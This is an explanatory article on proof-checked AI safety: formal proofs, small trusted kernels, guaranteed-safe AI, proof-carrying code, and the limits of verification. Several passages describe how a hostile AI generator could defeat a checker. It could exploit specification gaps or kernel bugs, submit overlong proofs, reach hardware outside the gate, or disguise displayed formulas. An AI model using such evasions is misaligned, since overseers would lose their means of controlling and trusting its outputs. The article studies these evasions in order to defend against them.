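# Getting safe results from an untrusted AI by checking proofs

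## Proofs, checkers and the parts of the scheme

Proof checking is a proposed way of getting safe results from an AI system that nobody has to trust. The AI, or *generator*, produces something people want, such as a computer program or the design of a device, and attaches a mathematical proof that it is safe. People then run the proof through a second program, the *checker*, which is small enough for them to understand completely. They use the output if the checker accepts the proof and otherwise discard it, however good it looks. This decision doesn't depend on how the generator works or what it may be trying to achieve.

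In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for basing AI safety on proofs. Most of the tools for this are much older, and come from mathematical logic and from engineers who check chips and aircraft software.

### What a formal proof is

An ordinary mathematical proof is an argument that one mathematician writes to convince others. It skips routine steps, and readers can misjudge whether it is correct. Harrison recalls in the 2008 survey article *Formal Proof* that mathematicians accepted a flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for a decade.

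A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact artificial language. Each line is either a starting assumption (an axiom or premise) or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed stock of rules. The most familiar rule is *modus ponens*: from "p" and "if p then q", write down "q". Here is a complete formal proof, with English standing in for the symbols:

1. The pump is off. (premise)
2. If the pump is off, the tank does not overflow. (premise)
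3. The tank does not overflow. (from lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

To check line 3, a program looks up the two lines it cites. It only has to confirm that one has the form "if A then B", that the other is A, and that the new line is B. The program needs no knowledge of plumbing, and the result would be the same if nonsense words replaced the pump and the tank. Checking a proof of ten million lines means making the same sort of comparison ten million times.

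Checking the proof does not show whether its premises are true. The three lines prove only that the tank does not overflow if lines 1 and 2 are true. If the pump is in fact running, the proof is still valid, but the tank may overflow. Much of the argument over proof-checked AI is about where premises like these would come from.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Harrison writes Proves(m, n) for "m is a valid proof of statement n", treating both proofs and statements as numbers. Given any m and n, a program can always work out whether Proves(m, n) holds. It is harder to find out from n alone whether any such m exists. Church and Turing showed that no program can settle this for every statement of first-order logic, the standard logical language, even with unlimited time and memory. A program can try m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may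 run forever if there isn't.

Proof assistants separate finding a proof from checking it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) describes a proof assistant as interactive software with which people prepare scripts of mathematical proofs that a computer can verify from the basic rules and axioms. The user states a theorem and gives some hints, and search programs called tactics fill in the steps. The finished proof then goes to the checker, called the *kernel*. Most recent AI-written proofs use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant.

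The search can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a Lean project, explains that if a faulty tactic produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. The textbook chapter *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the same division of labour, in which the tactic engine proposes proofs and the kernel accepts or rejects them.

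The criterion in that title, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, is that a proof assistant should be able to output its proofs in a form that a much simpler program can check. Such a proof is a *certificate*, data that lets the checker confirm a claim without repeating the search for a proof. One person can find a proof with software that nobody has inspected, and someone else can check it on another machine with a checker they chose themselves.

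The simpler program can be small. Harrison's proof assistant, HOL Light, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines, which Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* calls few enough for people to check by hand. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) lists PVS, Mizar and ACL2 among the systems with no such kernel, so their users have to trust much more code.

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether tactics or a language model produced it. In the project behind *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), no person reviews any of the proofs. The project relies on the kernel and on the statement proved, and gives no weight to the model's explanations, however fluent.

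### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Suppose a programmer gets modus ponens backwards, so that the checker accepts "A" on the strength of "if A then B" and "B". This now passes:

1. The tank does not overflow. (premise)
2. If the pump is off, the tank does not overflow. (premise)
3. The pump is off. (from lines 1 and 2, by the faulty rule)

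Both premises can be true while the pump is running, for instance if somebody left the drain open. An electrician who relies on line 3 may then get a shock.

The faulty rule also makes every statement provable, including "this output is safe" for any output. For any statement A, even a false one, and any true statement B that the checker can already confirm, ordinary logic allows a proof of "if A then B", because B is true. From "if A then B" and B, the faulty rule then yields A.

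A checker is *complete* if every true statement of the relevant kind has a proof that the checker would accept. Suppose the programmer forgets the rule for joining two lines with "and". The checker will then reject every proof of "the pump is off and the drain is open" from the premises "the pump is off" and "the drain is open", although the conclusion plainly follows.

For safety, an unsound checker is worse than an incomplete one. An incomplete checker makes people throw away an output they could have used, whereas an unsound one lets a dangerous output through with a certificate attached. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

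Harrison notes that, by results of Gödel and Tarski, any sound formal system can prove only some of the truths about the whole numbers. First-order logic does have rules that are both sound and complete for its purely logical truths, the statements that hold under every interpretation of their symbols.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for Lean checkers, tests whether they reject invalid proofs and accept valid ones. In one round, Lean's official checker rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the checker will reject the next invalid proof. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel while trying to verify a checker mathematically.

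The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes more than the kernel, and its size depends partly on where the proofs come from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or tamper with the user's system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class.

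For that class, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person first writes the theorem statement in a file on a trusted machine. Comparator builds the proposed proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the proof as plain data. It then replays that data through the kernel outside the sandbox. It also checks that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file, since otherwise someone could submit a valid proof of an easier theorem.

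Even after all this, the manual lists what the user is still assuming:

- Lean's logic is itself sound.
- The kernel implements that logic correctly.
- Comparator's own code works.
- The sandbox holds.
- The person who wrote the theorem statement made no mistake, and nothing about its presentation misleads.

No improvement in the software can remove the last item, unlike the others. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* gives the example of a proof assistant whose definition of integer multiplication does not represent multiplication. The kernel would still accept valid proofs about the defined operation, but people would misread them as proofs about multiplication.

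Physical products add to what users must trust. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a chip design in which the Lean kernel checks only the first link, from the specification to the design files that the project generates. The project had to use a separate program, Yosys, to run equivalence checks on two later links, down to the circuit that the design tools produce, because no general tool existed for importing the hardware language into Lean. Anyone who relies on the chip therefore also relies on Yosys.

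### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

A proof that an output is safe needs a mathematical statement of what "safe" means, and usually some mathematics about the world in which people will use it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a framework with a place for each. It has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
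- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* delivers a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is an AI that translates programs from C, an old language in which security holes are common, into Rust, a newer one. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain classes of security hole. The world model only has to state which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do. Other tasks need a much more extensive model, such as a model of how people come to harm if the specification is that nobody does. Whether engineers write that model by hand or with an AI's help, somebody has to judge whether it is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without any world model,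 a proof can only relate the AI's inputs to its outputs, and cannot cover the consequences of those outputs.

In the formal definition, a policy π is a rule that gives the AI's next action for every possible history of observations and actions. A specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to a policy π and a world model m, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls in a range that people have declared permissible.

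A verifier in this sense need not produce a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with various kinds of testing in between. Level 9 requires either an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold, or a formal proof that failure is impossible according to the world model. Level 10 also requires that people can read and follow the proof. They hold that strong guarantees need at least level 8, and that level 9 is enough for formal proofs. People need not understand the proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

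The *verifier* is the whole component that delivers the guarantee, and the *checker* is the only part of it that people need to trust. The verifier may well include a powerful AI that searches for proofs, but nobody has to trust that AI, just as Lean users don't have to trust a tactic. This works only if the verifier produces a certificate for the checker to check. If it returns only a number, such as an estimated one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a small program has nothing to check, and people have to trust everything that went into the estimate.

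### Proofs about an AI and proofs about its outputs

"Provably safe AI" can mean either that there is a proof that the generator G gives a safe result G(x) for every request x, or that there is a proof that a single output y is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* covers both. Its formal definition concerns whole policies, while the main text allows for a proof about "the AI system (or its output)" and describes a gate at which the verifier must approve every output.

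The checked-output argument needs only the proof about y. This is much easier than proving something about G, because a proof about G has to deal with its internals, which for a modern AI are a neural network of billions of numbers whose workings people mostly cannot understand. A proof about y does not involve the network, so it is the same whether y came from a trustworthy AI, a malicious one or random chance.

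Harrison uses Goldbach's conjecture to show how much harder it can be to prove a general claim than a single case. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have been unable to prove it since the eighteenth century. Proving it for the number 100 only requires finding two primes that add up to 100, such as 3 and 97.

Proving the output correct, instead of the network, simplifies the proof less when the output is itself a program. The Rust translation has to behave correctly on every input it may receive, so its proof must also cover all cases. But the generator can write the program with the proof in mind, and the program is still easier to reason about than the network that wrote it.

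In some uses, there is no time to find a proof about each output. A self-driving car that has to brake now cannot wait for a proof about that one action. In their driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore apply the guarantee to the driving system as a whole, with a backup system for situations outside its model. The checked-output scheme suits work that can wait for a proof, such as designs, programs, or DNA sequences that a laboratory wants to synthesise.

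The scheme also works only if everything the generator produces goes through the gate and the specification accounts for earlier outputs. Suppose a generator delivers recipes for two substances, each harmless by itself but poisonous when mixed. Separate proofs that each substance is harmless can both be valid. A proof about a whole policy would cover the combination, because a policy includes the history of earlier actions, but a proof about one output covers it only if the people who wrote the specification thought to include the earlier recipe.

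## The argument, premise by premise

Tegmark and Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), want gates of this kind in front of every machine that an AI could use to do great harm. They expect some powerful AIs to be hostile, since anyone can alter an open-source model for a malicious purpose, and they think training models to behave well does not protect against these. But even the most intelligent system cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, so people can accept a valid proof from a hostile AI.

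One example is a terrorist group that designs a virus with an AI's help and orders the virus's DNA from a laboratory. Under the proposal, data-centre chips would not run the uncertified AI. The laboratory's synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety, and neither would the drones meant to spread the virus.

To produce a program with a proof, somebody has to discover a method that works, write the specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave all of this to AI except the specification, which people would write with an AI's help. People would write the checker without AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark compared finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking a proof to confirming that what you found is a needle.

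Besides checking outputs, Tegmark and Omohundro want the most powerful AIs in use to be ordinary programs with proofs attached. Other AIs would extract these programs from neural networks. They also want a worldwide standard for chips that run only such programs. Someone who doubts this is achievable can still accept the narrower argument about outputs.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a clever enough AI may find it.

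This is right in principle for a finite machine with an exact description, because a proof could go through every state the machine can reach. But a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so the proof may be too long for anyone to write down. An AI that searches for a proof and finds none hasn't shown that the system is unsafe. In the physical world, a proof may also be missing because the axioms leave out a relevant fact. In the earlier three-line example, nobody could prove that the tank does not overflow without the premise that the pump is off, even if it never overflows.

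### The six premises

The narrower argument, about outputs, needs six premises:

1. For at least some useful tasks, there are safe outputs that have proofs of their safety.
2. The generator can find such an output and its proof with the time and computing power available.
3. The checker is sound.
4. The statement proved captures what people mean by "safe".
5. The world model is accurate enough.
6. Nothing from the generator reaches the world except outputs that the checker has accepted.

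Suppose an output reaches the world. The checker must have accepted it, because nothing else gets out. Since the checker is sound, the statement is true in the world model, and since the model is accurate enough, the statement is also true in the world. The statement captures safety, so the output is safe. This reasoning uses only premises 3 to 6 and doesn't depend on the generator's abilities or motives. It would hold even if the checker rejected everything. Premises 1 and 2 add that some useful outputs get through. Together, the six premises imply that people can get useful and safe results from an AI they don't trust.

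The conclusion covers only outputs that pass the checker. The same generator is as dangerous as before if someone else runs it on a computer without a checker. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want the hardware standard.

Some researchers doubt that the proofs exist. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a practical general AI will keep to its original goal. He adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. The paper also suggests that proving anything of interest about extremely complex systems is most likely impossible. These doubts mainly concern proofs about the AI itself, and people who only want proofs about its outputs can choose tasks whose outputs are simple. Goertzel's point about physics also applies to outputs, but a revision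 matters only if it changes a prediction the proof relies on. A new theory of particles, for example, is unlikely to change predictions of how fast water runs into a tank.

### A tank with a pump

For example, suppose a tank holds 10 units of water and starts with 5. In each time step, between 0 and 1 units flow in, and nobody controls how much. A pump removes 2 units per step when it is on. People ask the generator for a rule that switches the pump on and off so that the tank never overflows.

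If x is the level at the start of a step and w is the inflow, with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1, the world model is:

- with the pump off, the next level is x + w
- with the pump on, the next level is x + w − 2

The safety specification is that the level never exceeds 10.

The generator proposes to run the pump in every step that starts with the level at 7 or above. Nobody can test this on every possible sequence of inflows, because there are infinitely many. The generator therefore supplies an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can break. Its invariant is that the level is between 0 and 8. The checker has to confirm four things:

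- At the start, the level is 5, which is between 0 and 8.
- In a step with the pump off, the level begins at 0 or more and below 7. Adding between 0 and 1 leaves it at 0 or more and below 8.
- In a step with the pump on, the level begins between 7 and 8. Adding between 0 and 1 and taking away 2 leaves it between 5 and 7.
- A level between 0 and 8 is within the safety limit of 10.

So the invariant holds after one step, then after two, and so on for as long as the tank is in use. A few numerical comparisons are enough to cover every possible sequence of inflows. The result doesn't depend on how the generator came up with the 7 and the 8.

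Now suppose the generator proposes to switch the pump on only at 9.5. This rule is unsafe, but an engineer who tested it with the heaviest possible inflow, 1 unit in every step, would miss the problem. In that test, the level rises from 5 to exactly 10, the pump brings it down to 9, and the level then alternates between 10 and 9. But if 0.4 units flow in during the first step and 1 unit in each step after that, the level goes through 5.4, 6.4, 7.4 and 8.4 to 9.4. The pump is still off because 9.4 is below 9.5, and the next step takes the level to 10.4.

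No invariant can certify this rule. An invariant would have to allow the starting level of 5, and every step from an allowed level must lead to another allowed level. It would therefore also have to allow 5.4, 6.4 and every later level in that sequence, including 10.4, which is over the safety limit. No other kind of proof can work either, because the statement is false in the world model and a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement. The checker will reject any proof offered for this rule, whether the generator is trying to cause a flood or has made a mistake.

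The generator can still choose among the thresholds from 2 to 9 by its own criteria, because each has a valid certificate. The specification therefore needs to be strict enough that people would be satisfied with any output that meets it, even the one they like least.

### What each failure would cost

Any of the six premises could fail in the tank example:

| Premise | How it could fail | Result |
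|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs with proofs exist | Up to 3 units can flow in per step, more than the pump removes, so no rule is safe | People get no rule |
| The generator can find them | It finds the rule with threshold 7 but offers the invariant "between 0 and 7", which a step from 6.5 can break | The checker rejects a safe rule |
| The checker is sound | A bug in its arithmetic makes it accept the threshold of 9.5 | The tank can overflow |
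| The statement captures safety | The specification limits the level in the tank but not where the pumped water goes | The pump floods a neighbour's cellar |
| The world model is accurate enough | The engineers assumed an inflow of at most 1, but a storm brings 3 | The tank overflows |
| Only checked outputs get out | The generator can also reach the pump's switch over a network | The generator can flood the tank |

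If no provably safe outputs exist, or the generator can't find any, the scheme is useless but does no direct harm. It may do some indirect harm, since people who have paid for a generator and see only rejections will be tempted to loosen the specification or skip the check. An unsound checker, a wrong specification or an inaccurate world model is dangerous, and more so if people take fewer precautions because they have a certificate.

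However, not every error in the model or the specification is dangerous. If the engineers allow for an inflow of up to 1.5 when it never exceeds 1, the checker will reject some safe rules, such as the one with threshold 9, but it won't accept any dangerous ones. When engineers are unsure of a number, they can choose it so that a mistake makes the system less useful but not less safe.

How much harm a mistake can do also depends on the generator. Suppose the specification has a gap, so that one in a million of the outputs that would pass is harmful. A generator that picks among passing outputs at random will almost never produce a harmful one, but a hostile generator will search for one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a security mindset, which means designing every part to withstand an intelligent adversary.

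### Where the ideas come from

In 1968, de Bruijn conceived Automath, a language for writing mathematics that a computer could check. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls it the first theorem prover that actually worked. De Bruijn's *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* traces the idea to Leibniz and Boole, who lacked the machines to carry it far. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, people define the concepts and provide the proofs, and the machine checks them. In the scheme for untrusted AI, a machine also provides the proofs, and people are left with the definitions.

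Robin Milner chose a different design to save memory. His 1972 proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte. The next system, Edinburgh LCF, which *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) dates to 1975, kept the theorems and discarded the proofs (Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). Milner made "theorem" a special type of data, which a program could create only by applying the rules of logic to axioms or earlier theorems. People could write search programs as complicated as they liked, and the programming language enforced this restriction on all of them.

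Paulson points out that this design gives a sceptic no certificate to check independently, so they have to trust the kernel that ran the proof. The certificate that de Bruijn's criterion requires is an advantage if the proof comes from a hostile AI, because people never have to run code that the AI wrote. Paulson imagines a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by changing how formulas appear on the screen. He thinks designing a proof assistant to guard against this smacks of paranoia, but it is an ordinary precaution if the contractor is an untrusted AI.

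People can check many results besides mathematical proofs. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, studied how to check the results of ordinary programs. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, credit this work with bringing result checking to wide attention, but note that it mainly concerned standard programs, which return only an answer. Given an input x, a *certifying algorithm* returns both an answer y and a certificate, or witness, w. The checker accepts only if w proves that y is the right answer for x.

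The first example is colouring the dots in a network red and green so that every line joins a red dot to a green one. If this is possible, the witness is a colouring, and the checker tests each line in turn. If it is impossible, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The colours would have to alternate around the loop, but an odd number of lines would leave two neighbouring dots with the same colour. The user only has to understand why such a loop rules out a colouring. The programmer has to know that every network without a colouring contains one, since otherwise the algorithm might have no witness to return.

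McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also show that programmers can make any deterministic program certifying, in a weak sense, with little loss of speed if they have a formal proof that the program is correct. This second result doesn't help with an AI generator, because nobody has such a proof for a large neural network.

### Proof-carrying code

The closest forerunner of the scheme is proof-carrying code, which allows for the possibility that the person who wrote a program is an enemy. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to run a stranger's code inside its own core, at full speed and without risk. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), sets out the method more generally. A *producer* writes the code and a *consumer* runs it:

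1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It states which operations the code may perform, under what conditions, and what the code may assume when it starts.
2. The producer writes the code and computes its *safety predicate*, a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that this code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the safety predicate and sends the proof along with the code.
4. The consumer computes the safety predicate afresh from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof is a valid proof of exactly that statement.
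5. If it is, the consumer runs the code as often as they like, with no further safety checks.

If the consumer relied on the producer's version of the safety predicate in step 4, the producer could send dangerous code with a valid proof of something else. The same step also protects against tampering. If somebody alters the code in transit, the safety predicate normally changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If an attacker alters the code and the proof so that they still match, the altered code also obeys the policy.

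In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the operating system keeps a table with two entries for each user, a tag and a data value. A user's code may read both, but may change the data value only if the tag is not zero. For a short program that adds 1 to the data value, the proof has to show that the program reads only those two entries and writes only when the tag is not zero. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds to check this proof.

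The main experiment used four packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The operating system checked each filter once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times faster than filters in a standard system that interpreted and checked each one as it ran.

These filters had no loops. For a program with a loop, the producer also has to supply an invariant, which the consumer checks the same way as for the tank. The invariant must be true when the loop begins, each pass must preserve it, and it must imply whatever the policy requires at the end. Necula says finding strong enough invariants is very difficult in general, but this is the producer's job. The producer can also make the proof easier by changing the code, for instance by adding a test before a risky operation, and an AI generator could do the same.

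Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, tried to make the consumer's trusted base as small as possible. An earlier proof-carrying system for Java programs had a trusted base of 36,000 lines, and theirs has fewer than 2,700. The safety specification accounts for 1,865 of these. About 1,465 of them describe the instructions of the processor that runs the programs, and only 105 define what it means for a program to be safe. The "world" here is a single well-documented chip, yet the model of it makes up more than half of what the consumer has to trust.

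Appel and colleagues modelled only some of the chip's instructions and made the policy treat all the others as illegal. The checker therefore rejects some harmless programs that use the missing instructions, but the omissions don't cause it to accept a dangerous one.

### Omohundro's exchange with readers

After the 2023 paper came out, Omohundro replied to a reader's summary of the plan on LessWrong, an online forum. He wrote that the plan did not depend on trustworthy AIs at all, because anyone can produce a proof and others can check it without trusting whoever produced it. His example was Metamath, an especially simple formal system for mathematics. A checker written in 350 lines of Python can check all 40,000 theorems in the Metamath collection within a few seconds.

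The example supports the premise that people can build a sound checker. Several readers were more worried about the specification. One reader had described the requirement that an AI must not help terrorists spread harmful viruses as relatively basic, but another objected that nobody knows how to define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" mathematically. Nobody can even write a formula for whether a picture shows a dog. The closest substitute is a neural network trained to recognise dogs, and using that as the specification means trusting a neural network again. Another reader pointed out that if an AI translates the requirement from English into mathematics, people have to trust that AI, and may find the mathematics as unreadable as the network itself.

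Omohundro answered that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Programs should not access memory outside their own area, expose private information or run forever, and vehicles should not crash into things or hurt people. He expected the first rules for dangerous equipment to be digital versions of rules people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories. He agreed that working out the rules is far from trivial and thought it should be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade.

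This is a good answer for memory access, which Necula and Lee had specified exactly in the 1990s. It is much weaker for the rule against hurting people, which needs a definition of harm and a far larger world model. Laboratory rules also rely heavily on staff judgement, which a checker lacks. Omohundro suggested testing rules in detailed simulations of physical systems, and proving that the code does simulate those systems. But such a proof can only compare the code with a mathematical description of the system, which may be wrong.

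One reader asked what would stop somebody from proving that a plane will fly into any building its owner chooses. The checker wouldn't prevent this, because it only confirms that a proof fits a statement. Appel and colleagues therefore insist that the statement come from a trusted source and that the adversary supply only the proof. With planes, somebody would also have to stop the owner from choosing the statement, and Tegmark and Omohundro again propose mandatory hardware standards to do this.

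Another reader saw a conflict between those standards and developing new AI. Developers have to run a neural network to train it, long before anyone can prove anything about it, so chips that run only proven code would make training impossible. The checked-output scheme needs an exception to such a rule anyway, because its generator is an unproven network.

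## Why checking can be easier than finding, and when it is not

The scheme is worthwhile only if people can check a proof with much less effort and skill than it took to find it. For many problems they can, but some true statements have no proof, and others have proofs too long to be useful.

### Short certificates

Suppose you want to divide the numbers from 1 to 20 into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². There are about a million ways to assign 20 numbers to two groups. One that works is to put 5, 8 and 12 in the first group and everything else in the second. To check this, you only need to look at the six triples up to 20: 3-4-5, 6-8-10, 5-12-13, 9-12-15, 8-15-17 and 12-16-20. Each has numbers in both groups, so neither group contains a whole triple. Each additional number doubles the number of possible divisions, while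 the list of triples grows far more slowly.

The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class *P* contains the questions that a program can answer within such a time limit without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself.

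Most experts believe that NP contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it, so the gap between finding and checking is a conjecture, though a well-supported one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking the answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible with known methods. Internet security depends on this difficulty, and a fast method would undermine it.

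Searching for proofs has the same structure. The question is whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, and the certificate is the proof itself. Time is measured against both n and the length of the statement. The checker is equally safe whether or not P equals NP. If P equaled NP, and the method were fast in practice, an ordinary program could find every proof of reasonable length, and people would hardly need an untrusted AI for the search. If the two classes differ, no program can find short proofs quickly in every case, though an AI may still do so in many.

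The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is yes. When no division into two groups works, no known kind of certificate is always short. Safety claims often have this negative form, for example that no input makes a program misbehave. The invariant for the water tank was a short certificate for a claim about infinitely many inflows, but other safety claims may not have one.

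### Safe programs without proofs

Some true statements have no proof of any length. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a particular statement in any formal system that covers basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. The statement amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved it, the system would have proved something false, so a sound system can't prove it, and the statement is true. People can add it as an axiom, but the enlarged system then has an unprovable truth of its own.

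Gödel's completeness theorem, which Tegmark and Omohundro rely on, doesn't guarantee a proof of statements that are true of the ordinary whole numbers but false in some other structures that satisfy the same axioms.

Similarly, the explainer *Rice's Theorem* states that no general procedure can take any program and determine whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have that property or none do. So no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it is free of bugs.

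The checker only has to answer an easier question, which a commenter on the online essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* phrases as "Is this a proof that this program computes this function?"

Rice's theorem implies that every sound checker must reject some safe programs, no matter how clever the generator is. Suppose a program counts as safe if no input makes it print the word "launch". If a program is unsafe, a search through all inputs and running times will eventually find a run that prints the word. If every safe program had a proof that a sound checker accepts, a search through all possible proofs would eventually find that proof. Running both searches side by side would then determine whether any given program is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out.

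As with any incomplete checker, the loss is in usefulness, and it may be small, because people rarely need one particular program and the generator can choose one that does the job and has a proof. For example, a programmer who wants to be sure that a program stops can give every loop a fixed limit. The theorem matters in practice only for tasks where no safe solution has a proof, or where those with proofs are much slower or more expensive. It doesn't establish how common such tasks are.

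In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for software tools that establish facts about programs. They also formalize the common belief that discovering such facts is harder than checking proposed ones.

### Theorems with enormous proofs

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The certificate for 7,824 is one such division, which a computer can check in a second. To prove the result for 7,825, they had to show that every possible division fails.

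Heule and colleagues wrote the problem as a logical formula, with a true-or-false variable for each number's group. One program split the problem into a million cases by fixing the groups of some of the numbers. Another program showed that each case was impossible and wrote out a proof. A separate program checked all million proofs, and Heule and colleagues also had to prove that the million cases covered every possibility.

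| Item | Size or cost |
|---|---|
| Finding the proof | about 35,000 processor hours |
| The full proof | almost 200 terabytes |
| The full proof after compression | 14 terabytes |
| The certificate they published | 68 gigabytes |
| Rebuilding the proof from the certificate | about 13,000 processor hours |
| Checking the proof | about 16,000 processor hours |

The published certificate records how to split the problem into cases, so anyone who wants to check the result has to generate the proofs again. Generating and checking them takes about 29,000 processor hours, not much less than the original search. Once the problem had been split, checking was slower than solving, with the average case taking 61 seconds to check and 48 seconds to solve.

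The certificate is still valuable because it means nobody has to trust the search programs. Those programs used complicated rules for choosing where to split, and Heule and colleagues tuned the rules by hand to cut the estimated running time from 300,000 hours to 35,000. The program that wrote the problem as a formula does need to be right, but it has only 19 lines.

A short argument explains why 7,825 is impossible, but it doesn't remove the need for the long proof. In every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 can't join either group. This argument relies on every successful division having this pattern, which Heule and colleagues found by computer. They leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

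Some provable statements have only enormous proofs. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement of first-order logic, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. Another program could then decide whether the statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length. Church and Turing proved that no program can decide this for every statement. So for any program that calculates a length limit from the statement, some provable statements have only proofs longer than that limit.

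The largest Lean proofs now also strain ordinary computers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), lists a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with over 13 million lines and another project with over 50 million. Some people propose libraries of more than a billion lines. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has 2.5 million lines, and one of the newer checkers can check all of it in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. At that rate, 13 million lines would take about nine minutes and a billion lines about eleven hours.

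In practice, size causes other problems first. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, that he quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine. He succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, lent to him by Anthropic, the company that produced the proof. Compiling is more work than checking a finished proof, because Lean also reruns the tactics that build it. But de Moura writes that the current way of exporting proofs to independent checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects either. He wants more compact file formats and checkers that can recheck only what has changed.

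People who run a checker therefore have to limit its time and memory, and treat any proof that exceeds the limit as invalid. This means they reject some additional safe outputs. But if they accepted proofs that were too big to check, a hostile generator could get unsafe outputs accepted by making its proofs very long.

### A claimed conflict between safety, trust and ability

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue from ideas like Gödel's that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and as capable as people all at once. They define these words as follows:

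- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

One of their proofs concerns a system A that tells people whether programs always stop. In the simplest version, A always gives an answer, and always the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does this:

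1. It asks A whether this very program always stops.
2. If A answers yes, it runs forever.
3. If A answers anything else, it stops at once.

If A answered yes, the program would run forever and the answer would be false. So if A is safe, it never answers yes, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can solve the problem by this reasoning, but A can never give the right answer, so by the definition it is not an AGI.

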